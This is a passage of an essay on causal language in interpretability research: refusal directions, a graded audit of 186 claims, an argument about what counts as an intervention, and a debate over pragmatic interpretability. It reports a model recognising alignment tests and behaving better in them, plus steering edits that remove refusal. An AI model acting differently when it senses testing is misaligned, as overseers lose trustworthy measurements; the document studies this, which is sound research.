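Even the weak claim can be about the wrong concept. If a model refuses every harmful request in a dataset and answers every harmless one, the labels "harmful" and "refused" always match, and a probe could be detecting either. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusal, can suppress the refusal while the vectors still mark the request as harmful. Showing that a layer encodes refusal in particular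 therefore requires texts in which the labels differ, such as successful jailbreaks and harmless requests that the model refuses.

To say that a model "uses" the encoding, we need to show that changing it affects the output more than comparable edits such as removing random directions. The effect of projecting out $r$ is evidence of use. But Arditi and colleagues removed the direction everywhere at once, so the experiment doesn't show which layer uses it. It also doesn't show that the direction stands for refusal, since $r$ is by construction the difference between harmful and harmless instructions.

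A claim of mediation needs a cause as well as an effect. If the cause is the harmfulness of the request, we can test the claim by keeping the harmful request and setting the coordinate along $r$ to the value it has for a similar harmless request. Suppose the coordinate averages 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. Projection sets it to 0, which is typical of neither. Adding $r$ to the representation of a harmless request raises the coordinate from about 1 to about 5, which comes closer to the definition of mediation.

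"Controls" can describe what researchers can do or what the model does. A driver can stop a car with the handbrake, but this doesn't show that drivers normally stop that way. Researchers can control refusal by adding $r$, whether or not the model's refusals normally depend on $r$. Joshi and colleagues call a direction that works for steering a "control handle". Before calling it a variable of the model, they would want it to work on other kinds of text, to have specific effects, and ideally to combine with other interventions as a simpler causal model predicts.

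Calling something "the mechanism" also implies that there is no other. An edit that produces or prevents refusal cannot show this, because a different edit might do the same. Similarly, "a single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to change refusal, which the experiments support, or that only one direction does so, which later work contradicts. *Minionese* reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, each able to mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because a request raises safety concerns, exceeds the model's abilities, or is too vague. Each category had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest.

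Steering along these different directions nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it shouldn't. Removing directions left several components of refusal in place. The paper explains this by proposing that all refusals share a core of features, while further features shape the style of each category. From steering alone, one could easily have concluded that there was one mechanism.

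### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers word claims more strongly than their evidence supports. They took 186 claims about what happens inside models from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They graded each claim's method and wording separately on the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

| Level | Methods, for example | Wording, for example |
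|---|---|---|
| Association | Probing, inspecting attention | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "controls", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is at a higher level than its method. For example, using "encodes" to describe a probing result creates a gap of two levels.

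A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main grading. The researchers defined the levels, reviewed the reasoning for five example papers, and had 43 claims checked against the original papers. Of these claims, 84% needed no correction.

The audit found a gap in 99 of the 185 claims with valid grades (53.5%). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the wording. One paper described its results with "stores" in some places and "mediates" in others, so a more modest word was available.

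The exact percentage is less reliable than the general pattern. Seven language models graded all the claims again from the same instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. All seven models gave the same wording grade to only 34% of the claims. One of the seven, Opus 4.5, had found gaps in 53.5% of the claims the first time, but found them in 41.9% when given a single fixed prompt. The models were also trained on much of the same literature, so they may share the same mistakes.

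Joshi and colleagues measured how strongly a reader could take the words, not what the writers intended or whether the findings are correct. They graded "may encode" as if it were "encodes", and they note that "the circuit" may just name the circuit that someone found. Leaving out the gaps that rest only on such conventions lowers the share to 47.0%. They consider a range of 47% to 54% robust, but the rerun with Opus 4.5 falls below it.

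The convention for using "encodes" is unsettled, and their own use of it is inconsistent. Their grading instructions put the word on the counterfactual level, but their checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The choice affects the results because the two-level gaps typically came from probing results described with "encodes". If none of those 23 claims had a gap, the share of claims with a gap would be 41%.

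### Omar, Sofia and the intervention that always works

Even with better verbs, we can test the claim that making a person female changes the language model's answer only if someone has specified which edits count as making the person female. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that causal models generally leave this open, since they define interventions as changes to their equations without specifying which actions in the world correspond to those changes.

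They illustrate the problem with an invented dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, $A$ and $B$, which both average 0. Their variances are 1 and 2, and their covariance is 1. He knows that they have no common cause, but not which one causes the other. Sofia is sure that $A$ causes $B$ and tells him to set $B$ to 5. If she is right, $A$ should keep its average of 0 and its variance of 1. Omar makes three attempts:

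| What Omar observes | What Sofia replies |
|---|---|
| $A$ averages 2 and $B$ averages 0, with variances 4 and 7 | $B$ is not 5, so try again |
| $A$ is always 1 and $B$ is always 5 | You also intervened on $A$, so try again |
| $A$ averages 0 with variance 1, and $B$ is always 5 | As predicted, $A$ causes $B$ |

Sofia may well be right about $A$ and $B$, but the experiment doesn't support her, because she accepted an attempt only when it matched her prediction. Someone who believed that $B$ causes $A$ could do the same. They would predict that setting $B$ to 5 gives $A$ an average of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, conclude that Omar's last attempt had interfered with $A$, and have him keep trying until those numbers appeared.

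Sofia's standard follows the textbook definition, under which an action counts as an intervention on $B$ if it sets $B$ as intended, leaves the way every other variable depends on its causes unchanged, and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its result equals the model's prediction, so every model that fits the data from before the experiment also passes every experiment. They call this reading circular. It makes the arrows in a causal model meaningless as predictions, since $A \to B$ and $B \to A$ must predict the same result for any action that counts as the intended intervention under both models.

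One might hope to avoid this with a few sensible rules about which actions count. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four:

- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action cannot count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
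- An action that creates dependencies the model's graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Their impossibility result is that accepting all four rules leads back to the circular reading, at least for actions that change anything measurable. Suppose an action counts as some intervention $d$. Its result contains no forbidden dependencies, so some intervention in the model, perhaps a very complicated one, predicts that result exactly. The action must count as this intervention too. But it can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so $d$ must also predict the result exactly. An action can therefore never count as an intervention whose prediction fails.

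Researchers who use representation surgery face the same temptation. Suppose a researcher expects that changing gender in a biography's vector will change the pronouns but not the profession. The first edit leaves "he" in place, so the researcher concludes that it was too weak to change gender. A stronger edit changes "he" to "she" but also turns a paediatrician into a nurse, so the researcher concludes that it wasn't surgical. A third edit changes only the pronouns, and the researcher reports that gender affects pronouns and not professions. Any of these judgements could be correct, but a researcher who rejects every edit that doesn't produce the expected result leaves no way for the experiment to contradict the expectation.

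A researcher can choose an edit by its results and then test it on new texts without circularity, because the edit may fail there. But such a test supports only a claim about the edit, that moving vectors along this direction changes the pronouns. To support a claim about gender, the researcher also needs a way to check, without relying on the pronouns, whether the edit changed gender. The validation probes of Canby and colleagues are one such check, since they measure the concept in the edited vector before anyone looks at the model's answer.

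### Ways out of the circle

Experiments can count only if we give up at least one of the four rules. Jørgensen and colleagues work out several options, each with a drawback.

One option is to accept only "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off from all its causes. Researchers then can't explain away an unwelcome result by appealing to complicated interventions. In a version of the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL both average 0 with variance 1, and a score for heart disease equals $2 \cdot \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}$ plus noise. A model with only total cholesterol and heart disease fits the observed data if each extra unit of total cholesterol raises the score by 0.5. Suppose a diet raises average LDL by 1 and leaves HDL alone. Total cholesterol rises by 1, so the model predicts an increase of 0.5 in the score, but the actual increase is 2. The model is therefore wrong if the diet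 counts as an intervention on total cholesterol.

On the circular reading, the diet does not refute the model. A defender can say that the diet also intervened on heart disease, because the relation between cholesterol and disease changed. Then only diets that raise LDL and HDL equally count as pure interventions on total cholesterol, and for those diets the model's prediction happens to be right.

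A stricter option is to count any action that gives a variable its intended value as an intervention on that variable, whatever else the action changes. Omar's second attempt then counts as setting $B$ to 5, and it refutes Sofia's model even if $A$ causes $B$. For surgery, any edit after which a chosen probe predicts "female" would count as changing gender, so a side effect on profession would be evidence against a model in which gender does not affect profession. This rule prevents people from explaining away failed predictions by blaming the edit, but it also rejects useful models whenever someone finds an edit that is imprecise enough.

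The remaining main option is to count only the simplest actions that set the variable. If we pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week and they also take up exercise, their heart health won't show the effect of smoking. Taking up both is not the simplest way to take up smoking, so their behaviour doesn't count.

This requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the causal model, and whether the model counts as correct can depend on the measure. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a person who chooses among six places, 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd places give a reward of 1 and even places a reward of −1. A model with only the variables "side" and "reward" predicts that going left earns the positive reward two thirds of the time. This is correct if the simplest way of going left is to pick any place there at random. But if the simplest way is to take the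 fewest steps, the person always ends up at place 2, where the reward is −1, and the model is wrong.

A choice of this kind is already built into LEACE and MiMiC, which minimize squared distance. But we can't determine from squared distance whether the intervention on gender is the smallest edit or a slightly larger one that leaves formality unchanged.

Causal abstraction translates interventions on a detailed model into interventions on a simpler one. Jørgensen and colleagues object that this does not settle which actions count as interventions, because the same question arises for the detailed model. To know whether a diet counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, we first have to know which intervention on LDL and HDL it is. That would require a still more detailed model, and so on without end.

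They also show that an accepted abstraction can make wrong predictions under the strict reading. Suppose a variable takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and a simpler model represents it by two independent binary digits, with 00 representing 1. Setting the variable to 1 sets the second digit to 0. The simpler model predicts that the first digit will remain random, but it is always 0.

They make an exception for neural networks. A programmer builds a network as a causal model, and there seems to be no doubt about what it means to set a neuron to a value, so the regress stops there. This supports describing edits to vectors in causal terms, but it doesn't extend to concepts. Whether an edit is an intervention on gender still depends on the alignment map and how flexible that map is. The same question arises on a larger scale with training methods. A developer might try to increase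 a model's honesty by training on human feedback or on a written set of principles, and Jørgensen and colleagues point out that we have no shared intuition about whether these count as the same intervention.

### The case for speaking loosely

Avitan and colleagues say that they use causal language informally, so anyone who reads that statement is much less likely to be misled. Biologists likewise say that a gene is "for" a trait without meaning that no other gene matters. Causal language is also useful. Readers who see the word "intervention" know at once that the researchers changed something inside the model instead of only observing it, and comparing this work to experiments has encouraged researchers to add controls that probing studies lacked.

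Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They have given up the aim of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks, and judge research by "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks that stand in for an important goal. On this view, the value of a claim about a mechanism depends on the predictions it gets right. For example, if a single direction mediates refusal, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests, and anyone can test this.

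Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. It had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues conclude that "partial understanding sufficed".

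Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite edits to facts that revert when someone rephrases the question, and sparse-autoencoder probes that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that researchers can use causal theory to identify in advance which assumptions a method needs, and so where to expect it to fail.

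The Sonnet 4.5 example supports this reply, because we can't judge success on the task there without first settling the causal question. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues mention that the steering vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case the edit could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They don't believe this happened, but they call it an important confounder to check. The 8% figure is therefore useful only if the vector changed awareness of testing and little else, which is what the causal argument for surgery requires.

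The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nanda and colleagues warn that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. They also cite a case in which a proxy task exposed a false hope, when sparse-autoencoder probes failed on new data. The guarantees that Joshi and colleagues recommend also depend on assumptions, for instance that the data include changes in sentiment without changes in topic. When such assumptions are hard to check, testing a method under many different conditions may be a better use of time. Loose language does little harm in that kind of work, but it does more when someone relies on the claim in an untested situation, such as a new jailbreak.

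### What a precise claim would state

The checklist by Joshi and colleagues covers much of what a reader needs, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) adds that authors should test at least one of their assumptions and explain how the conclusion changes if it fails. Together with the problem of deciding what counts as an intervention, this suggests that a claim about surgery should specify:

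- the model, the layers and token positions, and the kind of text;
- the edit, as a formula with its strength, and the data used to choose it;
- the test for whether the edit changed the concept, fixed before anyone looks at the outcome;
- the outcome and the comparison, such as no edit, a random direction, or a swap of the whole vector;
- which later parts of the network could respond, and which the researchers froze;
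- other concepts that the edit may have changed, and other edits that might have the same effect;
- the cases to which the claim applies, and whether it concerns an average or a single text.

For refusal, a paper might report: "In this chat model, projecting out $r$ at every layer and position lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from $x$% to $y$%, while projecting out random directions left it near $x$%. We chose $r$ using a separate set of requests. We have not tested whether $r$ encodes refusal or harmfulness, whether other directions have the same effect, or whether the result holds for jailbreaks."
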